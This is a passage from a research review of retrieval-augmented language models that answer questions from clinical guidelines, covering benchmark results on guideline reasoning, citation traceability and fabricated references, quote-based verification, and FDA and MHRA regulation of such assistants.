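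Apawti did not run the model without retrieval and had no clinician check the answers, so it shows how retrieval fails on national guidelines but not how much it helps. The gain from retrieving local rules remains unmeasured for models this strong, even though the limits of their knowledge suggest that local rules are among the cases where retrieval should help them most.

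## Whether retrieval needs a model that reasons well

In the test by Zeng and colleagues, some models incorporated guideline changes much more fully than others, although all had the new evidence in their prompts. One explanation is that retrieval is useful only to a model that reasons well. The argument runs:

1. Applying a guideline to a patient takes inference, not just copying.
2. Weaker models infer poorly from the text they receive.
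3. So retrieved passages help only when the reasoning core, the language model that reads them and works out the answer, is capable.

A weaker model may still benefit from retrieval, even if it reasons less well about the passages, because it has more gaps in its knowledge for them to fill. Only experiments can show whether this benefit outweighs its poorer inference.

### From a guideline to a patient

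Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MedGUIDE*, turned 55 decision trees from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres, into 7,747 multiple-choice questions. One question describes a 32-year-old man with acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer. He relapsed after treatment, reached a second remission, and now needs treatment to consolidate it. To find the right recommendation, a model has to match four facts to the tree:

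- He relapsed five months after treatment ended, and the tree counts a relapse within six months as early.
- His earlier drugs were arsenic trioxide and ATRA, a form of vitamin A, but no anthracycline (a type of chemotherapy). This determines how to treat the relapse.
- He has reached a second remission, so the question is what should follow it.
- Other illnesses rule out a stem cell transplant, so the recommendation is more arsenic trioxide, for a total of six cycles.

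Some other branches of the tree end in a transplant of the patient's own cells or a donor's. A model that copied one of those recommendations would be faithful to the guideline but would recommend a treatment this man cannot have, because his comorbidities appear in the patient description and not in the guideline.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, built 1,586 decisions from NCCN guidelines, and a program classified them by the structure of the pathway:

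- In 920, the guideline permitted two or more treatments, and the model had to choose the one that suited the patient.
- In 348, the description lacked a fact that the guideline required, so the right answer was to ask for it.
- In 246, the model had to find the right pathway or section before it could choose a treatment.
- In 69, the model had to say what further evidence would decide between pathways.
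- In three, the guideline supported only one course of action.

These counts reflect how the researchers designed the benchmark, not how often such questions arise in a clinic, but they show how much of a guideline consists of choices. For 35.7% of the decisions, none of nine leading models answered correctly, and the failures were concentrated in decisions that required choosing a pathway first. Across the whole benchmark, which also includes colorectal cancer cases, a model named the correct next step in its reasoning but did not give it as its final answer in 3% to 9% of items.

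Many questions that clinicians ask need less inference than this. Three types are worth separating:

- A lookup question has its answer in one passage. An example is how slow a woman's breathing must be before staff withhold magnesium sulfate.
- A synthesis question needs facts from two or more passages, such as a drug that NICE recommends and its dose in the British National Formulary.
- A case question describes a patient, and the model has to work out which recommendation applies.

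The first premise holds for case questions and for many synthesis questions. For a lookup question, copying the right figure is enough.

### Thirty-three questions on a trauma therapy

Small models sometimes fail to use text that contains the answer. Pandey classified 2,588 such failures. Of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures, 61% were answers unrelated to the passage and 24% were refusals, though some refusals were probably reasonable because the passage did not really answer the question.

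Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025), in *CARE-RAG*, used a more controlled set of passages. Their source was the manual for written exposure therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients write about the trauma. They wrote 18 multiple-choice, 10 yes/no and 5 open-ended questions. Each question came with correct passages, misleading passages, or a mix of both. The table shows nine of the 18 models they list. The last column is a judging model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the passages supported the model's reasoning.

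| Model | Multiple choice | Yes/no | Reasoning supported by passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 50% | 0.773 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 75% | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 75% | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 87.5% | 0.830 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 70% | 0.870 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 80% | 0.839 |
| QwQ-32B | 72.2% | 62.5% | 0.839 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50% | 62.5% | 0.767 |
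| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 22.2% | 0% | 0.882 |

A model with 2 billion parameters matched GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 on multiple choice questions. This is only weak evidence against the premise that weaker models infer poorly, because 13 of the 18 models had perfect scores, so the questions were too easy to separate models that read well from those that don't.

The two models at the bottom of the table are distilled reasoning models, which are small models trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, here DeepSeek-R1. Their scores may not measure reasoning either. Random guessing on eight yes/no questions gives a score of zero only once in 256 attempts, and the judge rated the Qwen distillation's reasoning the third best supported of all 18 models. The prompt required answers in a fixed format, so the scoring program may have failed to read that model's answers.

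Potluri and colleagues do not report scores for each context condition, so the study cannot show whether misleading passages hurt small models more than large ones. Every multiple-choice score is a multiple of one eighteenth, which suggests that the scores are based on one answer per question instead of three. The yes/no scores are multiples of one eighth for the open models and one tenth for the proprietary ones, so the two groups seem to have answered different numbers of questions.

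A psychologist and a psychiatrist who reviewed the answers gave the clearest support for the premise. No model answered every reasoning question correctly, and the errors concerned a grey area of the manual. Many models accepted that a therapist may give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. Therapists usually do not comment on the content, but they can mention how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting was legible. The reviewers thought a model could fail this question and still give the right feedback in practice.

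### Rare cases with the right report in the prompt

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, ran a larger test of how having the right document affects a model's answers. Their benchmark, OGCaReBench, has 639 questions based on published reports of unusual patients whom standard guidelines do not cover. A language model changed details such as age and added unrelated illnesses, so that no question exactly matched its source. Physicians then checked every question. The models answered in free text, either from memory, with reports retrieved from a collection of 53,617, or with the source report (oracle context).

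The last two columns of the table are calculated from the scores Lee and colleagues report. The share of errors removed is the gain divided by the percentage of questions the model got wrong when answering from memory.

| Model | From memory | Top search result | Source report | Gain from source report | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0% | 76.8% | 89.8% | 33.8 | 77% |
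| o4-mini | 51.8% | 73.2% | 84.4% | 32.6 | 68% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 71.0% | 84.4% | 33.2 | 68% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 48.2% | 71.0% | 86.7% | 38.5 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6% | 71.8% | 86.5% | 39.9 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 37.6 | 68% |
| Llama 3-Med42 70B | 42.1% | 63.4% | 78.1% | 36.0 | 62% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 37.6% | 63.1% | 76.1% | 38.5 | 62% |
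| MedGemma-27B | 37.1% | 63.4% | 78.7% | 41.6 | 66% |

GPT-5.2 and o4-mini scored highest in nearly every retrieval condition, and Lee and colleagues conclude from this that reasoning ability affects how well a model does with retrieval. But these two models also scored highest without retrieval, so their rank with it does not show that they gained more from it. MedGemma, which scored lowest without retrieval, gained the most points.

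The gain is the share of questions a model misses from memory multiplied by the share of those errors that the report removes. This is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 34 points, for GPT-5.2 and 0.63 × 0.66, or about 42 points, for MedGemma. Stronger models tended to use the report to correct a larger share of their errors, which supports the premise about inference. Weaker models still gained more overall because they had more errors to correct.

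The models also failed in different ways when they had the source report. More than 40% of the errors by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude models came from answering a different question from the one asked, often by adding steps the report did not call for. MedGemma's most distinctive weakness was failing to take the answer from the report, which accounted for 35% of its errors. In one example of this kind of failure, a child had a blocked heart artery after a procedure, and doctors had already imaged the artery from the inside. The report's next step was a CT scan of the arteries, but the model recommended the imaging that the doctors had already done.

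Some of the stronger models' errors reflect strict marking. For a patient bleeding from an artery in the chest wall, the expected answer was emergency angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. An answer recommending angiography "with embolization" to stop the bleeding counted as wrong because it included the next step.

Retrieving more reports helped the strongest model and hurt a weaker one. Going from one report to five raised GPT-5.2 from 76.8% to 82.2% and lowered MedGemma from 63.4% to 59.8%. OpenBioLLM fell from 63.1% to 47.6% with three reports, but it probably didn't receive all the text, because three reports of average length and a question come to about 8,700 tokens and its limit is 8,000.

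GPT-5.2 wrote the original questions, graded the answers and came first, so its lead may partly reflect its roles in the test, although physicians agreed with 93 of the 100 grades they checked. The task is also easier in one respect than applying a guideline, because the source report describes nearly the same patient and states what the doctors did. The model has to recognise the match and extract the step, whereas with a guideline, which covers many patients, it has to work out which branch applies.

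### A guideline tree in the prompt

Li and colleagues tested this harder task by putting the NCCN decision tree for each question into the prompt. The table shows accuracy for eight of the models and the share of errors removed, calculated as before.

| Model | From memory | With the tree | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31.2% | 35.4% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.9% | 62.5% | 28% |
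| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6% | 67.1% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.5% | 74.0% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.5% | 76.9% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 60.1% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 60.8% | 78.3% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.4% | 77.5% | 37% |

The model with 1 billion parameters could hardly use the tree. Every model in the table with 4 billion or more parameters gained between 13 and 20 points, except DeepSeek-V3, whose tiny gain is hard to explain by ability. The similar gains across model sizes match the pattern in OGCaReBench. But the share of errors removed rose from 28% for Qwen3-4B to 47% for Llama-3.1-70B, so larger models were better at following the tree.

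Even the best models chose the wrong endpoint for more than one question in five when the correct decision tree was in the prompt. Search errors could not have caused these mistakes, and the models had only a handful of options to choose from, so this is strong evidence that applying a guideline is difficult in itself.

The questions may understate that difficulty. The leukaemia question gives the plan, six cycles of arsenic trioxide, before asking for the appropriate next step. Another question, about a boy whose bone cancer had spread to his lungs, ends by asking whether to consider whole lung irradiation, which is the correct answer. Answering from memory, GPT-4.1 still chose a different option and overlooked that chemotherapy had cleared the lung tumours. With the tree, it traced the boy's treatment to the right branch.

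### More reasoning over the same text

Comparisons between models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because a model that reasons better usually also has more knowledge. A cleaner test gives the same model the same retrieved text and changes only how much it reasons.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, came close to testing whether retrieval needs a model that reasons well. They gave 16 models a complete guideline and a patient case, and asked for each step of the decision as well as the outcome. The test had 7,458 cases from 440 English and Chinese guidelines. In a second version of the test, the model had to ask for the patient's details one question at a time. Two Qwen3 models came in both an "instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "thinking" version, which reasons at length first.

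| Measure | Qwen3-30B, instruct → thinking | Qwen3-Next-80B, instruct → thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome, full case given | 63.0% → 63.0% | 63.9% → 66.2% |
| Mismatch with the guideline's steps (lower is better) | 34.3% → 50.2% | 37.3% → 51.3% |
| Correct outcome, model asks for details | 16.6% → 22.7% | 22.0% → 26.3% |
| Dialogues completed | 97.4% → 76.2% | 98.7% → 80.0% |

When the prompt contained the whole case, the thinking versions gained 0 and 2.3 points on the outcome, and their steps matched the guideline less well. Extra steps may explain some of the mismatch, since the measure penalises steps that are not in the guideline. When the models had to ask for the details, thinking raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points, even though the thinking versions failed to complete about a fifth of the dialogues. Reasoning seems to have helped more when the model had to decide what information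 it needed.

The two versions of each model also differ in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. GPT-5.2 extracted the decision steps and wrote the cases, but the researchers found problems in fewer than 1% of the cases they sampled.

Across all 16 models, accuracy on the full cases ranged from 57.6% to 75.8%. A leading general model did not necessarily follow a guideline much better than a small one. GPT-5.4 scored 63.1%, close to Qwen3-8B at 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 75.4%.

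Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, varied the prompt while keeping the patient data the same. The model had to choose which lung cancer treatment scenario in the guidelines applied to a patient. They compared its choices with those of a program that follows the guideline's rules mechanically.

| What made the choice | Exact scenario | Right group of scenarios |
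|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% |
| Model with the guideline's rules for each scenario | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| The same, with nine worked examples added | 35.4% | 93.3% |
| Rule-following program | 79.9% | 94.2% |

Adding the text of the rules raised the score by 21 points, so a small model can benefit from guideline text even when it reasons poorly. With step-by-step reasoning, the model chose the right group much more often but was no better at choosing the exact scenario. The model still scored about 20 points below the program because it made mistakes applying rules that were already in its prompt.

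Lu and colleagues tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so a stronger reasoning model might close the gap. They also used a keyword program to extract the correct scenarios from clinicians' treatment plans, and no clinician independently reviewed those scenarios. The rule-following program also depends on a language model, which has to read the patient's record first. In a related test, the program's exact agreement was 67.0% when it worked from structured facts, but 24.7% when it worked from a free-text summary and a cancer stage that the model had guessed.

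Research in many steps did not reliably improve answers. A version of o4-mini that does its own research this way scored 53.5% on OGCaReBench, only slightly above the 51.8% that o4-mini scored from memory. With five retrieved reports in the prompt, o4-mini scored about 77%. Lewis and colleagues suggest that reasoning may also explain why o4-mini gave more unsafe answers than GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, but the two models differ in other ways.

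Three experiments outside medicine suggest why the results vary with the question. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tested Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5 on the same text, with and without thinking. The gain from thinking was largest (15.4%) for questions that required joining several facts and smaller (8.0%) for counting questions, which follow a single item through the text.

*TimeStampEval* (2025) tested models on finding the timestamp of a given sentence, which is pure lookup. A large thinking budget raised accuracy from 37% to 77% with a badly arranged prompt, but only from 89% to 96% with a well-arranged one. Some of the apparent need for reasoning may therefore come from badly arranged prompts.

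Reasoning can also interfere with copying. *RecaLLM* (2026) had models solve a maths problem and then look up the result in a list in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct value 80.6% of the time when asked for it directly, but 40.7% of the time after reasoning, even when the researchers had supplied the exact entry to look up. If the same happens with guidelines, a model could reason its way to the right drug and then copy the wrong dose.

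### Missing knowledge or weak reasoning

Retrieval may instead mainly replace missing knowledge and so help weaker models most, as it did in the guideline tests by Vollmer and colleagues and by Sivakumar and colleagues. Kim and colleagues also report that their improved retrieval generally helped models less the higher they scored from memory. Across 25 models, *MedGUIDE* scores from memory correlated more closely with scores on a medical knowledge test than with scores on an instruction-following test (rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.71).

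*MDIA* (2026) similarly attributes 62.8% of the cases where its diagnostic system scored zero to facts the model did not reliably know, such as a 2017 update on preventing heart infections. The developers forecast that guideline retrieval would add 3 to 5 points.

How much knowledge a model lacks does not fully explain whether retrieval helps it. The small models that Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested had gaps in their knowledge, but they lost accuracy with retrieval. In *MedGUIDE*, the 1-billion-parameter model lacked the most knowledge but could barely use the tree that supplied it.

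The two readings fit different types of question:

| Question type | Evidence that passages replace missing knowledge | Evidence that reasoning matters |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | With the right passage in the prompt, small models can come close to large ones, and all models answer questions about invented facts | Weak, since extra reasoning helps most when the prompt is badly arranged and can make copying less reliable |
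| Synthesis | The model still needs every relevant passage | Thinking helps most when a question joins several facts, though this evidence comes from outside medicine |
| Case | Guideline trees and case reports add similar numbers of points for weak and strong models | Stronger models usually correct a larger share of their errors, and all models still make many |

In the neurology study, GPT-4o scored lower on patient cases than on knowledge questions, which fits this division, although the search may also have worked less well for the cases.

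The original conclusion that passages help only a capable reasoner is therefore too strong. A more defensible conclusion is that a model must be able to find and use the relevant statement, and beyond that point reasoning affects only how many errors the right passage corrects. Models with a few billion parameters can often do this for lookup questions. On case questions, better reasoners score higher, but weaker models can gain as many points or more from retrieval because they start lower.

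This version applies when the search supplies the right passage. Bad passages can still harm a strong reasoner's answers, as GPT-5.4's losses with conventional retrieval showed. This version also doesn't settle how much reasoning effort a leading model needs for guideline cases. To measure that, researchers would have to give one model the same correct passages at several levels of effort and score lookup, synthesis and case questions separately.

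## Traceability of an answer to its source passages

A model can recommend the wrong treatment even when its prompt contains the right guideline text, so clinicians need a way to check a guideline assistant's answers. Most systems offer citations for this. Traceability means that a reader can follow each claim in an answer back to the exact passage that supports it, and an answer with many citations can still lack traceability.

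### Four conditions

Suppose an assistant tells a midwife to withhold magnesium sulfate if the woman is taking fewer than 16 breaths a minute, and cites page 204 of a WHO guideline. How much the citation is worth depends on four conditions:

- Presence: the claim has a citation.
- Existence: the cited document and page are real.
- Support: the text on that page backs the whole claim, including its numbers, its strength and the patients it covers.
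- Use: the model took the claim from that text.

A model can cite a source that does not exist, because it can make up a plausible title as easily as a plausible dose. *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3 in selected PET/CT clinical scenarios* reports that DeepSeek-R1 cited an article on delayed imaging in prostate cancer, with an author, a journal and a year, but the article could not be found.

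A cited source can also be real but not support the claim. The midwifery assistant MAM-AI gave advice on prednisolone from one passage but cited a different one, a student exercise.

A passage can support a claim that the model did not take from it. A model that learned the 16-breath threshold in training can write it from memory and attach the WHO passage, which happens to agree. A midwife who opens the page will find the claim confirmed, so the difference hardly matters to her until WHO changes the threshold. A model that reads the number from the passage will give the new one as soon as someone updates the collection, while a model that relies on memory may keep giving the old one and cite a page that contradicts it.

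To test whether a model used a passage, researchers have to change the passage and see whether the answer changes. Bergamaschi and colleagues did something close to this when they gave models a superseded edition, and the models tended to follow it. Most citation checks only compare an answer with a text, so they can show whether the text supports the answer but not whether the model used it.

Even an answer that meets all four conditions can be wrong for the patient. For example, an assistant can correctly cite an old guideline whose threshold a newer one has replaced. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates whether a source suits the user's situation from whether it exists and supports the claim. It warns that an ordinary list of citations often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes not even that.

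### Identifiers, versions and page numbers

Whether a reader can follow a citation depends on what the program stored when it split the guidelines into passages. In MAM-AI, every passage starts with a header. The header of the magnesium passage gives the source ("WHO_Complications_2017"), the page (204) and a content identifier, or CID ("c5c7acd564ff3c8b"). The section titles follow on the next line.

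The source name and page number let a nurse find the recommendation in the published document. The CID is a hash, a code calculated from the passage's text with a standard formula. The same text always gives the same code, but changing "16 breaths" to "14 breaths" would give a different one. A passage therefore keeps its CID when someone adds or edits other documents, which would not be true if the program numbered the passages in order.

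Ren also records a checksum for each document, the same kind of code calculated from the whole file, and releases the collection in numbered versions. MAM-AI uses version 0.3.0. A hospital that later has to investigate an answer can load that version and search exactly the text that the nurse's device searched. Without a version number, a citation to page 204 may lead to a page that has since changed.

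Identifiers also make it easy to check that a cited passage exists, because a program can compare each identifier in an answer with those of the passages in the prompt and reject any that do not match. Vollmer and colleagues ran a similar check when they compared the models' citations with their search logs.

The program calculates a hash from the text that the parser extracted, so the hash won't reveal a parsing error, such as a dose put in the wrong column of a table. It also can't show whether WHO has published a newer edition.

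The length of the cited text also affects traceability. A link to a 156-page PDF meets the requirement that the source exist, but the reader still has to search it for the evidence. A link to a passage of several hundred words shortens the search, and a quoted sentence almost eliminates it. Each claim also needs its own link, because one citation at the end of a paragraph does not show which of the paragraph's claims the source supports.

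### References that came from no passage

Kim and colleagues compared the references in GPT-4o's and Llama-3.1-8B's answers with the 16 passages each model had received. Some references matched none of the passages, so the model had produced those references itself.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| References per answer | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| References that matched a retrieved passage | 88.9% | 64.9% |
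| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| References that matched no retrieved passage | 11.1% | 34.5% |
| Share of these that the team could not verify to exist, in a checked subset | 13.3% | 77.2% |

If the checked subset is typical, about 27% of all of Llama's references may not exist, compared with 1.5% of GPT-4o's. Supplying passages doesn't stop a small model from making up references.

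Of the passages the two models cited, 41.3% and 43.0% were relevant, compared with about 22% of the passages in the prompt, so both models chose better than chance. Kim and colleagues judged relevance by must-have statements, so a passage that supports a true but unimportant sentence counts as irrelevant. These figures therefore measure how well the models selected evidence, not how often the citations supported the claims next to them.

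Newer models also give faulty references. The PET/CT imaging study checked the references that GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek-R1 gave on 27 tasks. Two of GPT-5.3's answers and three of DeepSeek-R1's contained an invalid reference, and only nine and ten answers, respectively, had fully valid references. More often, a link was outdated or a reference was too general to follow, such as a cancer staging manual cited without a page number.

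### Whether the cited text supports the claim

Checking whether a source supports a statement takes much longer than checking whether the source exists, because someone has to read it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated the check for support with a program called SourceCheckup, described in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They gave seven models 800 common medical questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources.

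Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the response. Even when GPT-4o searched the web, about 30% of its individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement. Doctors' independent assessments supported these findings. An unsupported statement can still be true, so these figures are not rates of medical error.

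*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* covers 157 studies of medical retrieval systems, of which only 12 (7.6%) tested whether citations were correct. The 12 do not include studies that only showed that their answers had citations.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether recent models' answers were supported by guidelines. One language model wrote 222 questions from three American Heart Association guidelines and the American Diabetes Association's standards of care, and another chose the relevant sections for each question. Fourteen models then answered from the same sections. After every clinical claim, the model had to name a section and copy a short quote from it.

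The team then used a program to check whether each claim had a citation and whether the quote appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, next judged whether the quote supported every point of the claim. It saw only the question, the claim and its quotes, not the full guideline.

When a claim was only partly supported because it added a detail, the same model searched the full sections for the missing evidence. The table shows eight of the 14 models and gives all figures as shares of each model's claims.

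| Model | Had an accurate quote | Quote supported the whole claim | Supported after searching the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
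| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The weakest models in the table often failed at quoting and citing, before their sources could be checked for support. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 altered many of its quotes and wrote summaries with no citations.

The stronger models quoted accurately but often too little. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote gave the dose and the purpose but not the 12-week start. A reader who saw the quote next to the claim could easily assume that it supported the whole claim.

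Of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims, 347 added something that the quote did not contain, and the search found the missing evidence for 316 of them. Most of the added details therefore came from text in the model's prompt, or at least agreed with it. Another 40 claims overstated the strength of a recommendation, for example by turning "should" into "must". These are more serious because they misstate what the guideline panel decided, and a longer quote would not correct them.

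Claim length explains part of the gap between models. Longer sentences need more evidence, and the two larger Claude models wrote more of them than GPT-5.4. But both Claude models also scored lower than GPT-5.4 on claims of similar length. When the prompt required quotes for every point, support improved for most models, though a gap remained.

The judge's verdicts look fairly reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its decisions, and it agreed closely with both (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The questions were easier than those asked in practice, because each had its answer in one of the four guidelines. Zhang and colleagues describe the conditions as close to the best case, so support could be lower when a guideline does not cover the question.

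### Checking each statement after the answer

Another approach is to look for evidence after the model has written its answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o answers a question using retrieved guideline passages, then splits the answer into single facts, with a median of seven per answer. For each fact, the program retrieves seven new passages, and GPT-4o judges the fact true or false against them. It rewrites false facts, checks them again up to three times, and then revises the answer.

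The program may link a sentence in the answer to a passage that was not in the prompt when the model wrote the sentence, so a reader can use the link to confirm the fact but not to learn where the model got it.

Medically trained reviewers checked the verdicts on four sets of questions. Sensitivity is the share of false facts that the system caught, and specificity is the share of correct facts that it accepted.

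| Questions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to develop the system | 78% | 96% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 new ones on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real cases from a tumour board | 46% | 99% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 100% | 7.7% | 3% |

The system caught only about half of the false facts on questions that the team had not used to develop it, so clinicians cannot treat a "true" verdict as proof. The gain on tumour board cases, in which specialists discuss the treatment of individual patients, is more encouraging because those questions were the closest to practice. But a single scientist, supervised by a physician, rated all 40 cases.

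The abstract reports a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%, but this comes from a different model, MedGemma-27B, on the questions used for development. GPT-4o detected 50% of hallucinations on those questions and 38%, 25% and 0% on the other three sets. Hallucinations made up no more than about 2% of the 400 to 520 facts in each set, so detecting one more or one fewer would change these percentages a lot.

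GPT-4o ranked the correct supporting passage first for 75% of facts and among the top three for 91.9%, better than ranking by embedding similarity. If the system showed only one link per fact, a quarter of the links would lead to the wrong passage. The whole process used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

### Printing the guideline's own lines

The most direct way to keep an answer faithful to a guideline is to quote the guideline instead of having a model write the answer. In *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026), a model first picks the one guideline that fits the question. A program then numbers every line of that guideline and gives the text to the model, which returns only line numbers, and the program prints those lines. The model writes no clinical text, so it cannot invent a dose or change "consider" to "offer".

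Asking a model to copy the text itself is less reliable. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 66% of GPT-4.1-mini's quotes and 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's matched the guideline. The risk depends on the model, since all quotes from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched.

Ive and colleagues compared line selection with several prompts, including one that asked for the smallest safe set of sentences. Three clinicians on the team rated answers from gpt-oss-120b to 96 questions about short acute care protocols at University College London Hospital.

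| Clinicians' rating | Line numbers | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Very relevant | 69.8% | 85.4% |
| Relevant | 26.0% | 8.3% |
| Irrelevant | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| Complete, with nothing unnecessary | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

Line selection had no major omissions, while one in six answers from the prompt for the smallest safe set left out something important. But the line-number prompt instructed the model to include a line when in doubt, and its answers were longer, averaging 109 words compared with 39 for the reference answers.

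Selecting too much text became a problem in longer documents. On ten NICE guidelines that averaged 5,224 words, GPT-5-mini's selections averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers. The selections contained 94% of the words in the reference answers, but only 15% of the selected words were in the reference answers.

A different method worked better on long guidelines. One model drafts an answer from memory, and a second copies the guideline sentences that support, add to or correct the draft. With GPT-5-mini, this method found 92% of the reference words in 193 words of output. The draft probably helps, and can mislead, in the same way as the rewritten queries that Kim and colleagues tested.

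Extraction prevents invented text but leaves other errors possible. Four of the 96 answers were irrelevant, and an exact quotation can still come from the wrong guideline for the patient. The system chooses one guideline per question, so it cannot combine NICE's choice of drug with a dose from the British National Formulary. It also can't work out which branch of a guideline applies to a patient or explain why, so the clinician has to do that. Most of the hospital questions were short lookups, such as when to repeat a blood test, and did not require such reasoning.

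Ive and colleagues did not include tables or flowcharts, which often contain doses and decision rules. The system's answer on when patients with kidney stone pain can go home left out a criterion on the stone's size and position that was in a separate table. The clinicians considered this omission minor, but a missing dosing table could matter much more.

### What regulators ask

In the United States, citations can affect whether a guideline assistant is a medical device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current final guidance on how the Food and Drug Administration interprets them. A transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) gives the criteria as follows:

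- The software does not process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, which can include clinical practice guidelines.
- It supports health professionals with recommendations and does not replace their judgement.
- It enables them to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

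Traceability is most relevant to the independent review criterion. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA also recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm.

The criterion sets no minimum share of claims that a source must support, so it is unclear how a regulator would treat an assistant whose quotes are accurate but cover only part of each claim, as most of Claude Opus 5's quotes did.

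According to an article in National Law Review, FDA will also consider how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. An assistant for treating heavy bleeding after birth could therefore count as a device even if all its citations are correct, because the midwife may not have time to read them.

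The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) tested a guideline assistant in its AI Airlock programme, which works with developers to find out where the rules for medical devices do not fit AI. The assistant, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, was one of four products in the programme's pilot, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025. MHRA describes it as a medical device that lets clinicians search NICE guidelines with ordinary questions.

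According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, the pilot aimed to establish how well retrieval reduces SmartGuideline's hallucinations and how to improve the quality of its recall. It also looked at non-determinism, where a model can answer the same question differently each time. The report is not formal guidance, so it does not set a level of traceability that developers must reach.

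Vladika and colleagues note that medical chatbots with retrieval may fall into class IIa, a medium-risk class, under the European Union's medical device rules. They consider traceability part of the trustworthiness that those rules require.

### Whether clinicians open the citations

A citation protects a patient only if someone checks it. None of the experiments described above measured how often clinicians open one.

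In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study of American and Dutch physicians, some said that they checked the references a model gave, mostly by looking at how reliable the source was. Others relied on their own knowledge or gut feeling, or questioned the model further. Checking references gave physicians a sense of security, but looking at a source's reliability tests only whether it exists and is reputable. The sense of security would be misplaced if the source did not support the model's claim.

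Citations may also increase trust in an answer without making it more accurate. Vladika and colleagues cite a randomised trial, involving some of the same researchers, in which clinicians trusted recommendations much more when the system split them into separate claims linked to guidelines. Higher trust is useful if the links are right, but it could make clinicians less careful if a quarter of the links lead to the wrong passage.

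Citation design affects how much work it takes to check an answer. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 made about three claims per answer, so a doctor could read the quotes beside them in well under a minute. Finding the same evidence in a linked 5,000-word guideline would take much longer. Short quotes make checking quick but, as the aspirin example shows, they can leave out the detail the doctor needs to check.

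## Filtering, routing and supplying the whole guideline

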